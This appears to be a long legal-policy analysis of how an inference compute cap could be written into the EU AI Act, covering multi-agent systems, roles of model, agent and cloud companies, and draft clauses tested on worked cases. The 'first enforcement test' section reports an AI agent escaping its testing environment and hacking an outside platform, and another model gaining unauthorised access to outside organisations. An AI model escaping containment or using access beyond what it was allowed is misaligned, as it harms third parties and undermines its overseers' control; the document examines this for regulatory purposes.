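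The reply to BSA, found in paragraph 75, is that companies would design products so that no part was high-risk if each part were classified separately. Under the Act, authorities can already re-examine a provider's classification and impose penalties if the provider misclassified a system to circumvent the rules. But that power helps little if every module is correctly classified and only the combination does harm. Some lawyers have welcomed the rule for this reason. The law firm Freshfields reads it as preventing companies from using split architectures to avoid the high-risk class, with only a limited exception. In an article from another firm, Pinsent Masons, a lawyer named Horion calls the treatment of several components as one overarching system "a particularly helpful signal" as agentic systems spread.

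The reply is strongest where one company designs all the parts, because that company chose how to divide the system and can see all of it. It is much weaker against BSA's own example, where a supplier knows nothing about the final product. A cap could accept BSA's point about suppliers and still add their components' computation to the total, because counting computation is a separate question from assigning blame. The duplicate-remover's operations could count towards the recruitment tool's rate without the duplicate-remover's developer having to slow down.

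The complaint about vague boundaries is harder to answer for a cap than for the Act. Under the Act, a provider unsure about classification can assume the stricter one, prepare the documents and keep selling. Under a cap, the same caution would mean running more slowly every day, so companies near the limit would dispute whether each component counts. A drafter would do better to ask whether one agent's output entered another agent's input during the measured period, which can be checked in logs, than whether its influence was "material".

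### What legal scholars propose

Scholars writing on agents largely accept that the AI Act covers them but disagree about how much that helps. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that most agents qualify as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk. They criticize three assumptions behind the Act: that AI systems "can be meaningfully bounded at deployment", that their risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that the law can divide responsibility among people in clearly separate roles. These assumptions may work for conventional AI, but they "become brittle" when agents act and adapt by themselves.

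The opening example is an office shop. The AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude to stock a vending machine and set its prices to make a profit. The agent lost money, partly by selling novelty metal cubes below cost. Months later, Anthropic repeated the experiment with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. Results in Anthropic's offices improved substantially, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

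Gardhouse and colleagues use the episode to show how unpredictably agents can fail, but it is also a small example of the counting problem. The shopkeeper and the chief executive worked on the same task, so a cap should add their computation together. Running a vending machine is not an Annex III use, so the complex-system rule would not determine whether the two agents are one system or two.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue from the Act's difficulties that what they call artifact-centric regulation, meaning rules built around discrete models or systems, will probably miss risks that arise when agents operate in real settings. They also argue that rules that rely on providers to disclose information don't deal with the "many hands problem", where responsibility for an agent is divided among the several companies that develop and deploy it, and they doubt that occasional inspections are enough.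 For a cap, this suggests identifying the unit while it runs, not when someone puts it on the market. A team that grows from 10 to 1,000 agents in a morning goes from 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s without anyone launching a new product.

Nannini and colleagues are more confident in the existing law. In their view, the legislators chose to regulate "AI systems, not architectural patterns" so that they would not have to rewrite the definition whenever designs changed. They conclude that an agent satisfies every element of the definition in Article 3(1). "Varying levels of autonomy", for example, covers both an agent that asks permission for each action and one that never asks. They accept that earlier scholars found real tensions between agents and the Act, but think this work neglected the technical standards and related EU laws that providers have to follow.

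They propose a twelve-step compliance process. They consider classifying an agent's architecture less important than making an exhaustive inventory of its external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. But they conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

Gardhouse et al. and Nannini et al. both find that the Act's definition covers agents, and both see serious trouble with agents that keep changing after deployment. They differ on the remedy. Gardhouse et al. think policymakers need to change course soon, while Nannini et al. would apply the present requirements strictly and fill in the details through standards. The second view is quite persuasive for most of the Act's duties, because a provider can document and test an agent without settling how many systems it has. But a cap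 depends on where one system ends and another begins, and the criticism by Gardhouse et al. is strongest on that point. Legal work on the counting problem is starting to appear, including *How to Count AIs*, a forthcoming article on liability by Yonathan Arbel and colleagues.

The inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend could still be adapted to a cap. A list of data flows and connected systems would give an inspector most of what they need to work out which agents pass data to one another, but it would have to record what happened in each measured period as well as what the provider designed. There is no agreed format for these records yet. The standards meant to cover logging were still working drafts in early 2026. By October, according to the European Parliament, the standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, and were still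 developing the rest.

### Overseeing the orchestration layer

In many multi-agent products, one piece of software, called the orchestration layer, divides the job, starts and stops the agents, and passes results between them. It suits oversight because it holds the list of agents on the job and can slow them all down together. Nannini and colleagues make a related security point about limiting an agent's permissions outside the generative model. A limit in the surrounding software holds whatever text the model produces, whereas an instruction in the prompt works only if the model follows it. The same reasoning favours putting a speed limit in the orchestration layer.

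In the earlier job that ran on five companies' models, the coordinating software sent all the requests, so its log would contain five streams of work for one task. An inspector who could convert the tokens into operations would calculate the full 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s from that log.

Some teams of agents have no orchestrator. They can coordinate by reading and changing a shared code repository, much as volunteers on an open-source project do. In that case, an inspector would have to look for the link between the agents in the repository's history. A rule that counted agents as one system only if they shared an orchestrator would also encourage companies to remove it.

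Even where the layer exists, it often runs on the customer's computers while the models run on the providers' chips, so whoever can see the whole team of agents usually can't count its computing operations.

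## Deciding who must comply

The duty to stay under a cap should fall on someone who can both measure and reduce the rate of computation. A company that trains its own model, owns its chips and runs its own agents can do both. When separate companies do these jobs, each has only part of the information, and the roles in the AI Act were not designed to combine it.

### What each role can see and control

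*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the Article 3 definitions of provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. One company can provide the model and another can provide the system built on it.

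A model provider that serves its model through an API can calculate operations from token counts and slow or refuse requests, but it often can't tell which requests belong to the same task. Once it has handed over the weights, it can't count the computation or slow it down.

The provider of an agent product designs the orchestration layer, so it can limit how many agents a job may start. If the provider runs the product itself, it can also monitor every agent on the job. If customers install the software on their own machines, the provider can only build in a limit, which customers might remove.

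A deployer chooses the task and can stop it. The deployer may also be the only party that knows two jobs bought from different vendors belong to the same project. But few deployers can count the operations a job uses.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in managing the risks of agents. Model providers have more expertise and resources, while system providers and deployers know more about how people use the product. They also cite American experience of software vendors passing risk management to end users, which works badly when the users have little practical control. A cap that bound only deployers would have the same weakness.

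### One job, three suppliers

Suppose a model company licenses the model with 100 billion weights as a sealed package, which others can run but not inspect. An agent company runs the package on 400 H100s that it rents from a cloud company, and sells teams of agents to business customers. An insurer orders a rewrite of an old accounting program. The product assigns 1,500 agents to the job, each processing 50 tokens per second:

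1,500 agents × 50 tokens per second × (2 × 10^11) FLOP per token = 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

That is 50% above the hypothetical cap of 10^16 FLOP/s. The agent company knows the first two numbers, the model company knows the third, and the cloud company knows none of them. The cloud company can see 400 chips running at half their peak speed, or 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s in total, but it can't see that the insurer's job uses the equivalent of 30 of those chips.

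| Company | Role under the AI Act | What it can measure | What it can slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | provider of a general-purpose model | operations per token | nothing, after delivering the package |
| Cloud company | none | total load on the rented chips | the chips, but not one chosen job |
| Agent company | provider of an AI system | agents and tokens in each job | the insurer's job alone |
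| Insurer | deployer | its own orders and bills | its own job, by cancelling it |

The agent company is in the best position to comply. It could cut the team to 1,000 agents, or hold all 1,500 to about 33 tokens per second. A law could easily require the model company to disclose the one number the agent company needs from it.

However, the agent company knows only about its own product. If the insurer gives half the work to a second vendor, each vendor runs 750 agents at 7.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s and stays under the cap, even if the two teams exchange code all day through a shared repository. The rules would therefore also have to require the insurer to tell each vendor about the other.

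### Companies that only host computing

A company that only rents out chips has no role under the Act. Article 3(8) defines an "operator" as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor, and such a company is none of these. It could become a distributor by offering another company's AI system on the EU market, perhaps through an online catalogue. But the definition of a distributor mentions only AI systems, so a catalogue containing only models might not make the company a distributor.

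The Act affects data centres indirectly. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must protect the model's physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, so it has to put suitable terms in its contract with the host. A cap could work the same way where the model provider chooses the host, but in the example the agent company chose it.

The power to inspect has the same gap. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the new Article 75a (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* page) lets the office's officials enter an operator's business premises in the EU. Rented chips in another company's data centre fit that description awkwardly at best. A data centre in Virginia is outside the EU and so isn't covered, even if the operator owns it.

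Aguirre's proposal, by contrast, starts with the chips, because it relies on the countries that host them and on controls in the hardware. *Keep the Future Human* would also impose strict, joint-and-several liability for creating and operating the most dangerous systems. Victims would not have to prove fault, and could recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible companies. Together, these measures put the burden on whoever creates, provides or hosts a large model.

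The AI Act instead applies according to where a product is marketed or its output is used. It binds providers that market models or systems in the EU, wherever they are based, and foreign providers and deployers whose systems produce output used there. The Act therefore covers a system in Virginia that answers users in Paris, which Aguirre would leave to the United States to cap. It may not cover a foreign company that rents chips in Ireland to serve customers only in Brazil, though Aguirre's plan would require Irish law to limit it. Adding Aguirre's numerical cap to the Act without changing the Act's scope would miss some chips in Europe and cover others that European inspectors cannot visit.

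Regulating hosts is attractive because there are few large ones and they can cut the power. But a host that can't tell jobs apart can't apply a per-job limit. Its duty would have to be narrower, such as recording which customer used which chips and slowing a customer down when an inspector orders it.

### How Article 25 moves provider duties

Under Article 25 of the Act, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk afterwards, or changes another system's intended purpose in a way that makes that system high-risk. If the insurer adapted the general agent product to rank job applicants, the insurer would take over the provider's duties for that use.

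According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the 2026 amendment then requires the original provider to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system into a high-risk one.

A cap could borrow the AI Act's idea that duties pass to whoever takes control, but it would need a different trigger. Under the Act, the insurer becomes a provider if it adapts three agents, which together use 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, to rank applicants. If it expands its programming team from 10 agents to 1,500, it remains a deployer because the system's name and purpose haven't changed. Under a cap, responsibility should pass to the insurer when it gains control over the number and speed of agents, for instance by installing the software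 on its own servers.

The exemption for suppliers would also have to be removed. Otherwise, the model company could prohibit high-speed work in its licence and then refuse to disclose the model's operations per token.

Article 25(4) comes closer to covering hosts. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with companies that supply tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs. Rented computing is arguably such a service. But the agreement is meant to support compliance with the high-risk rules, so it would not apply to the accounting job.

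### Supervising the model and the system together

Under the amended Article 75(1), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the AI Office supervises an AI system when the system and its general-purpose model come from the same provider or undertaking. The office has had this responsibility since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines designated under EU law.

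There are exceptions for systems related to critical infrastructure, the administration of justice or products covered by the EU's product-safety laws, and for certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The AI Office is responsible for deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking as the provider. The EU explains in the recitals that it wanted more coherent supervision, given the reach of these systems, and that other deployers should stay under national authorities.

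For a company that builds agents on its own model, this pairing would suit a cap well. One supervisor could obtain the operations per token from the model team and the number of agents from the product team, and the company could not prevent this by moving one team into a subsidiary. The AI Office can also order the company to give access to its systems and keep the relevant data, both of which an inspector would need to reconstruct a rate.

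The pairing does not help with the job with three suppliers. The AI Office would supervise the model company, a national authority would supervise the agent company and the insurer, and nobody would supervise the cloud company. If the agent company belonged to the model company's group, the AI Office would supervise both, although the computation would be the same. The pairing also leaves out a company that downloads someone else's weights and runs 10,000 agents on them.

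Under Article 75(3) of the AI Act, if a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply the information the Office considers relevant within 30 days. That is a reasonable period for a question about documentation, but a job can exceed a speed limit and finish in an afternoon. To enforce a cap, the supervisor would therefore need the technical figures beforehand.

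### Military, research and internal use

The Act's exclusions matter most for the largest teams of agents, which may never become products. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that anyone, including a private contractor, markets, puts into service or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the contractor also sells the system to civilian customers, the Act applies to the civilian use.

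Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on systems and models before they reach the market or enter service. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act also excludes systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under its rules on prohibited practices or transparency.

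Recital 97's exception for a company's purely internal use of its own model applies only if the use does not affect people's rights and no product for third parties depends on it. Summarising old engineering notes would probably qualify. Ranking the company's own job applicants would not, because it affects their rights. Writing most of the code for a commercial product arguably would not either, because the product depends on that work.

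Models with systemic risk don't get this exception. But the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in pre-release research, so a laboratory can argue that an unreleased model isn't yet a general-purpose model and therefore can't be one with systemic risk.

Suppose the laboratory uses such a model to run 10,000 agents that design its successor. They compute at 10^17 FLOP/s, ten times the hypothetical cap, with no customer, product or finished release. This is close to the runaway development that Aguirre wants to prevent, but it is also the activity that Article 2(8) most naturally excludes. If the agents run on a model that is already on sale, the model duties apply to that model, but the laboratory can still argue that the project is research on an unreleased model.

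Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. A laboratory in Paris that relies on its agent team every day might therefore have put it into service even if it never sells it, while a laboratory in California that does the same has not supplied anything for use in the EU.

### The first enforcement test

Regulators are now testing how far the Act applies inside laboratories. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the companies had already handed over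 documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

Some lawyers told the press that the research exclusion exempts testing from the Act. The Commission interprets the Act more broadly. It told *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that providers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, responded that the Act is product legislation and that using its powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

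*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exclusion. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

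An escape hardly counts as real-world testing, even though the hacked organisations were real, because Article 3 defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The exception for real-world testing therefore doesn't settle the matter. The Commission's argument about risk assessment is stronger, at least for models that a company later releases.

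Success would help a cap less than it appears to, because it would establish a provider's duty to assess the risks of its internal work but no limit on how fast that work runs. These incidents also came to light because agents attacked outsiders. A team that stays inside the laboratory and only computes too fast harms no one who could report it, so enforcing a cap would depend on routine records.

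### What the Commission can do now

The Commission has had powers over model providers since August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or if the documents don't show whether the provider complies. It can ask for access through an API or to the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to meet its duties, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine providers for breaking the rules, refusing access or ignoring a required measure. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the evaluation power as covering models before release, which Gori and others consider unsettled.

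The Commission could perhaps use Article 93 to slow down one model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might restrict internet access until a provider has dealt with safety problems. A temporary speed limit would be a similar measure, but it would bind one provider after one evaluation, and the level of the limit could be disputed. Pandit also noted that a provider can respond by shutting down the model and using a different one.

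These powers do not amount to a general inference cap, because they enforce the Act's existing duties, none of which limits FLOP/s. Articles 91 to 93 also apply only to providers of models, so they do not reach the agent company, the insurer or the cloud company. Ordering a laboratory to withdraw a model from the market has little effect if the laboratory never placed it on the market.

The AI Office would also have trouble checking the numbers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers object that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims, such as those about compute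 use.

### What new legislation would have to add

The OECD Recommendation's term "AI actors" covers anyone with an active role in a system's lifecycle, including some hosts. But the Recommendation is not binding, so a government that wanted to make hosts comply would have to put the duty into its own law.

An EU cap would need new legislation that did at least the following:

- made exceeding the rate unlawful in itself, without first requiring proof of systemic risk;
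- placed the main duty on whoever controls the number and speed of the agents, including a laboratory that uses them only internally;
- required model providers to disclose operations per token, and hosts to keep records and carry out orders to slow a customer down;
- applied to chips in the EU even when they serve customers elsewhere;
- switched off the research exclusions for work above a set rate.

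The last change would be the most contentious, since universities and companies rely on those exclusions. Setting the rate well above what ordinary experiments use would leave most of them unaffected. The change may also have a weaker legal basis. The legislators based the 2026 amendments on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise rules for the internal market, and a system that nobody sells has less connection to that market.

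The EU could not close the military gap in the same way, because its member states remain responsible for national security. Each state would have to bind its own forces, probably under an international agreement. Aguirre's plan likewise relies on governments agreeing to limit themselves, starting with the United States and China.

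## Drafting the clause and testing it on cases

A drafter can see how much the choice of capped unit matters by writing the same cap in four ways and applying each version to the same cases. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is 10,000 times the hypothetical cap in the earlier examples. At that limit, a mass-market chatbot can exceed the cap under two versions but stay far below it under the other two. On moderate assumptions about the model, a team of 10,000 agents working on one problem stays below the cap under all four.

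### Four illustrative clauses

The clauses below are illustrations and would need more detail before enactment. They share three definitions. "Inference" means running a trained model to produce outputs, as opposed to training it. The "rate" is the average number of inference operations per second over any 60-second period. An annex would convert operations at different precisions into a common measure.

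> System clause (illustration): No one may run an AI system, as defined in Article 3(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, at a rate above 10^20 FLOP/s.

An illustrative clause could read: "The provider of a general-purpose AI model, as defined in Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act, must keep the combined rate of all running copies of the model at or below 10^20 FLOP/s."

> Configuration clause (illustration): Running copies of one or more AI models form one configuration if they work on a shared task and pass outputs to one another, or to a common process that selects or combines those outputs. This applies whatever the task is and whoever supplies the models. Whoever controls the number or speed of the copies must keep the configuration's rate at or below 10^20 FLOP/s.

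> Graph clause (illustration): Whoever delivers an output of an AI model must ensure that the computations that could have changed that output did not exceed a combined rate of 10^20 FLOP/s. Effects through rounding, timing or shared queues do not count. Computations that came before a significant human change to the input do not count either.

The configuration clause adapts the Commission's draft complex-system rule but replaces the high-risk purpose with coordination. Its wording on selecting outputs covers agents whose attempts at a proof fail, because a checking program had to reject those attempts.

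### The cases and the arithmetic

The calculations keep the earlier assumption of two operations per weight per token, but count only active parameters, the weights that a model uses for a given token. With 100 billion active parameters, the cap allows

10^20 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^8 tokens per second.

Every case uses a model of this size.

- The chatbot has 12 million simultaneous sessions with unrelated users, at 50 tokens per second each. That makes 6 × 10^8 tokens per second, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s.
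- The team has 10,000 agents working on one problem at 100 tokens per second each. That makes 10^6 tokens per second, or 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Nobody else is using the model.
- The two-provider team is the same, except that 5,000 agents run on one company's model and 5,000 on another's.
- The small firm sells the recruitment tool, which now rents the chatbot's model through an API. It handles 200 separate ranking jobs at 50 tokens per second each, for a total of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

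Twelve million sessions is a heavy but conceivable load. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and 12 million is 1% of them. If 1% of users were receiving text at every moment, the average user would receive text for about 1.7 hours a week, so the figure is more plausible for a busy hour than for an average one.

| Case | System clause | Model clause | Configuration clause | Graph clause |
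|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unrelated users | 1.2 × 10^20, over (10^13, under, if each session is a system) | 1.2 × 10^20, over | 10^13 per session, under | 10^13 per session, under |
| 10,000 agents, one model | 2 × 10^17, under (2 × 10^13 if each agent is a system) | 2 × 10^17, under | 2 × 10^17, under | up to 2 × 10^17, under |
| 10,000 agents, two providers | 2 × 10^17, under (2 × 10^13 if each agent is a system) | 10^17 per model, under | 2 × 10^17, under | up to 2 × 10^17, under |
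| Small firm on the rented model | 2 × 10^15, under | over, because the chatbot uses the same model | 10^13 per job, under | 10^13 per job, under |

The team runs at 1/500 of the cap and a fifth of Aguirre's reporting level of 10^18 FLOP/s, so its owner wouldn't have to file a report. On the same assumptions, a team would need five million agents to reach the cap. The chatbot exceeds the cap under the model clause, and also under the system clause if a court reads "system" as the whole service, even though no conversation uses more than a ten-millionth of the permitted rate. The small firm fares worst under the model clause, because it may lose access to the model when the chatbot gets busy, even though it accounts for only about 1/60,000 of the model's computation.

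### Changing the assumptions

These verdicts depend on three numbers that companies often keep secret: the size of the model, the speed of each agent, and how much text an agent reads for each token it writes. The next table uses different values of these numbers for the team of 10,000.

| Assumption changed | Team's rate in FLOP/s | Compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 × 10^17 | 1/500 |
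| 10 billion active parameters | 2 × 10^16 | 1/5,000 |
| 1 trillion active parameters | 2 × 10^18 | 1/50 |
| 1,000 output tokens per second per agent | 2 × 10^18 | 1/50 |
| 20 new input tokens for each output token | 4.2 × 10^18 | about 1/24 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 1,000 tokens per second and 20 input tokens together | 4.2 × 10^20 | 4.2 times the cap |

A larger model, faster agents or more reading would each take the team past the reporting level but leave it well below the cap. All three together would put it over the cap. That combination would need about 840,000 H100s at half speed, but a drafter still shouldn't promise that a team of 10,000 will always stay under the cap.

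Input tokens need careful counting because agents often resend the same long text, and a token with stored results takes much less computation than a new one. An inspector could ask for the separate counts of input, cached input and output tokens that OpenAI uses to bill some enterprise customers. The two-operation rule also leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. In a conventional design with 100 billion parameters, attention can more than double the computation per token once the text reaches 100,000 tokens.

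Whether the chatbot exceeds the cap depends just as much on its number of active parameters. With 20 billion, its rate would be 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is within the cap under every clause.

Google's traffic shows how a service could pass the cap by growing. Its APIs were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute in July, according to its chief executive (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). By late October the figure was nearly 32 billion, up from 7 billion a year before (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). If a single model with 100 billion active parameters had handled all of it, the rate would have risen from 2.3 × 10^19 to about 1.07 × 10^20 FLOP/s in a year and passed the cap between July and October. The traffic actually runs on several models, so outsiders can't tell whether any one of them came close.

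### The Navier–Stokes team

In September 2026, OpenAI used a team of this size to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* confirms that the team had 10,000 agents running on a model that the public could not use.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company divided its agents into groups and gave different groups different versions of the problem. Agents could exchange messages within a group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The successful group had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once and reached its answer about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while resolving the problem and produced about 130 billion output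 tokens.

Those figures give an average of about 410,000 output tokens per second, or 41 per agent if the group of 10,000 produced all of them. They can't be converted to FLOP/s, because OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor the number of input tokens. For the run to reach the cap, the model would need about 120 trillion active parameters counting output tokens alone, about 5.8 trillion with 20 new input tokens for each output token, and about 1.2 trillion with 100. A public report of tokens alone therefore wouldn't let an inspector check compliance.

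The system clause arguably covers the Navier–Stokes run, since OpenAI describes "a system of coordinating agents powered by our internal model". That clause uses only the definition in Article 3(1), so the research exclusions in Article 2 don't apply to it unless legislators put it into the AI Act itself. As drafted, the model clause probably wouldn't apply to the run at any speed, because it uses the definition in Article 3(63), which excludes unreleased research models.

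Under the configuration clause, it is hard to decide where the team ends. After some time, OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and gave the groups, including the successful one, new prompts based on those insights. The researchers had also prompted agents with the solution to a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents had found that solution in about 50 hours.

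If these prompts link the groups, the configuration is larger than 10,000 agents. Across all the problems OpenAI tried, agents produced about 300 billion output tokens, 2.3 times the Navier–Stokes figure, although some of that work may never have influenced the proof. If the researchers' part in preparing the prompts breaks the link, each group counts separately. The clause does not mention people, so an inspector would probably treat groups that received one another's results through Codex as one configuration. A court would need a rule on human review to count them separately.

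The messages also show that a test for coordination needs to cover a longer period than a test for speed. If the 10,000 agents sent all 2.7 million messages, each sent one about every 20 minutes on average. About 510 messages went out in an average minute, so at most about 5% of the agents sent anything in that time. An inspector who looked for links only within the 60 seconds used for the rate would find only parts of a team. The configuration clause should therefore use one-minute periods to measure computation but the whole task to identify links.

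Slow, short messages also make hardware enforcement harder. *Keep the Future Human* suggests limiting which chips may connect. This could work for training, which currently needs very fast links between chips. But agents that together exchange about nine text messages per second could run in separate clusters and communicate through ordinary computers.

### A limit low enough to catch the team

The limit has to be below 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s to catch the team of 10,000. Suppose legislators choose 10^17, a thousandth of Aguirre's figure. The team is at twice the limit under the configuration clause, whether it uses one provider or two. If it uses two, it complies under the model clause, because each model runs at exactly 10^17.

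The lower limit also catches many services if the unit is the product or the model. The smaller chatbot from the earlier examples runs at 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, the same rate as the team. Under the model clause, or the service reading of the system clause, any limit that catches the team also catches that chatbot. The mass-market chatbot would run at 1,200 times the limit. Under the configuration clause, a single chatbot session runs at a ten-thousandth of the limit, so legislators have plenty of room to set a number between the session's rate and the team's.

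Heavy business users are closer to the limit. According to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), the heaviest user inside OpenAI used about 100 billion tokens a month, and OpenAI had found a heavier user outside the company. That is about 38,000 tokens per second on average, or 7.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s on the assumed model. If all the work happened in 176 office hours a month, the rate would be about 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, a third of the limit. Pichai says that nearly 500 Google Cloud customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in a year. A customer at that threshold averages about 32,000 tokens per second, or 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, across the whole company.

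A limit of 10^17 under the configuration clause would therefore not affect most current businesses, unless they use much larger models or concentrate their work into short bursts. But if the heaviest user's consumption grew as fast as Google's API traffic did over the past year, its office-hours rate would pass the limit within a year. The clause would also cover 10,000 agents designing a drug or rewriting a bank's software, because it deliberately applies regardless of purpose. Legislators who wanted to allow such projects could require a permit above 10^17 and ban use outright only above a higher rate.

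A fixed limit would also become less effective as software improved. *Keep the Future Human* cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If agents improved at that pace, a team equal to 10,000 of today's agents would need 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s after a year, which is below the limit.

The Euler result is a more serious problem for the lower limit. Under the assumptions used for the larger team, 100 agents run at only 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, a fiftieth of the limit, though the real rate is unknown for the same reasons as before. To cover a team that small, the limit would have to be below the average rate of OpenAI's heaviest user. The number of agents working together evidently doesn't reliably indicate how difficult a task they can do, especially when a better model becomes available. An inference cap can limit how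 much computation goes into one task at a time, but at any level businesses could tolerate, it would still allow small teams with very capable models to work.

### How the system clause is likely to fail

The system clause will most likely fail because companies split their products. The mass chatbot is 20% over Aguirre's limit, so its owner could launch a second brand, move half the users to it and run each service at 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

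An inspector could notice this by comparing the rates reported for each system with the company's total token bills and examining how the services are built. Two brands look very much like one service if they share weights and user accounts, and software sends each request to whichever brand has spare capacity. The inspector could also use the same records to find a team of agents that its owner registered as hundreds of separate systems, if they also asked where each agent's outputs went.

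Legislators could fix the clause by adding together all services from one business group that share weights and infrastructure. The extra text is short, and most of the records already exist. But the chatbot would have to go back to 10 million simultaneous sessions and turn away or slow down the other two million. The fix also would not cover a team assembled from different companies' products.

### How the model clause is likely to fail

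The most common error under the model clause will be to mistake a model's popularity for speed. An inspector can recognise this from how use is divided among customers. If a model is at its limit but its largest customer accounts for a thousandth of total use, the cap is restricting the number of customers. Use that rises and falls with office hours would also suggest this, though a coordinated team could produce the same pattern. The small firm would probably notice the problem before the inspector did, when its requests started to fail.

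Legislators could raise the limit for popular models and add a separate limit for each customer, but this would require checking whether customers who appear separate are really the same one. Resellers complicate that check because one account may serve thousands of unrelated people.

Large companies can avoid the limit more easily by using more models. Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, or about 1.2 × 10^9 per second, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. One model with 100 billion active parameters would need 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s to handle them, more than twice Aguirre's limit. Three such models splitting the tokens equally would each need about 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s and comply.

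The gap for unreleased models is easy to close in the drafting. The clause could define its own "covered model" to include models in research, as long as they run above a set rate. The practical drawback is that inspectors would have to enter laboratories and handle commercially sensitive product details.

### How the graph clause is likely to fail

Nobody can apply the graph clause while the work is going on, because the full graph exists only once the output does. When an agent tries an idea on the first day, its owner can't know whether the attempt will influence the proof on the fourth. A company can check a limit like this only afterwards, so the limit works as a rule for penalties, but an operator can't use it to decide when to slow down.

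An inspector who gave the same logs to two auditors could get two different counts. In the Navier–Stokes case, one auditor might count the Euler agents and every group whose insights went into a prompt, while the other might decide that the researchers had changed the input significantly and stop counting there. Both could defend their counts under the clause, and the company would prefer the smaller one.

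Hardware could record some of what the auditors need. The remote "governor" in *Keep the Future Human* could license inference in small amounts, such as 6 × 10^21 FLOP per minute to enforce a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s. The governor can enforce a total on a known group of chips, but it doesn't show which of their computations influenced which output.

The graph clause can be repaired by counting only recorded exchanges between models running on the same task. The number is then reproducible and available while the task is running, and the clause becomes nearly the same as the configuration clause. This leaves out indirect influence, such as when an agent reads a web page that another company's agents wrote a minute earlier. That loss seems acceptable, because tracing every such page would take a lot of work and would usually link unrelated agents.

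### How the configuration clause is likely to fail

The configuration clause depends on finding links, so it is most likely to fail when somebody hides a link or no single company can see it. In the two-provider team, for example, each provider sees 5,000 agents at 10^17 FLOP/s, and at the lower limit each would report that its customer was complying.

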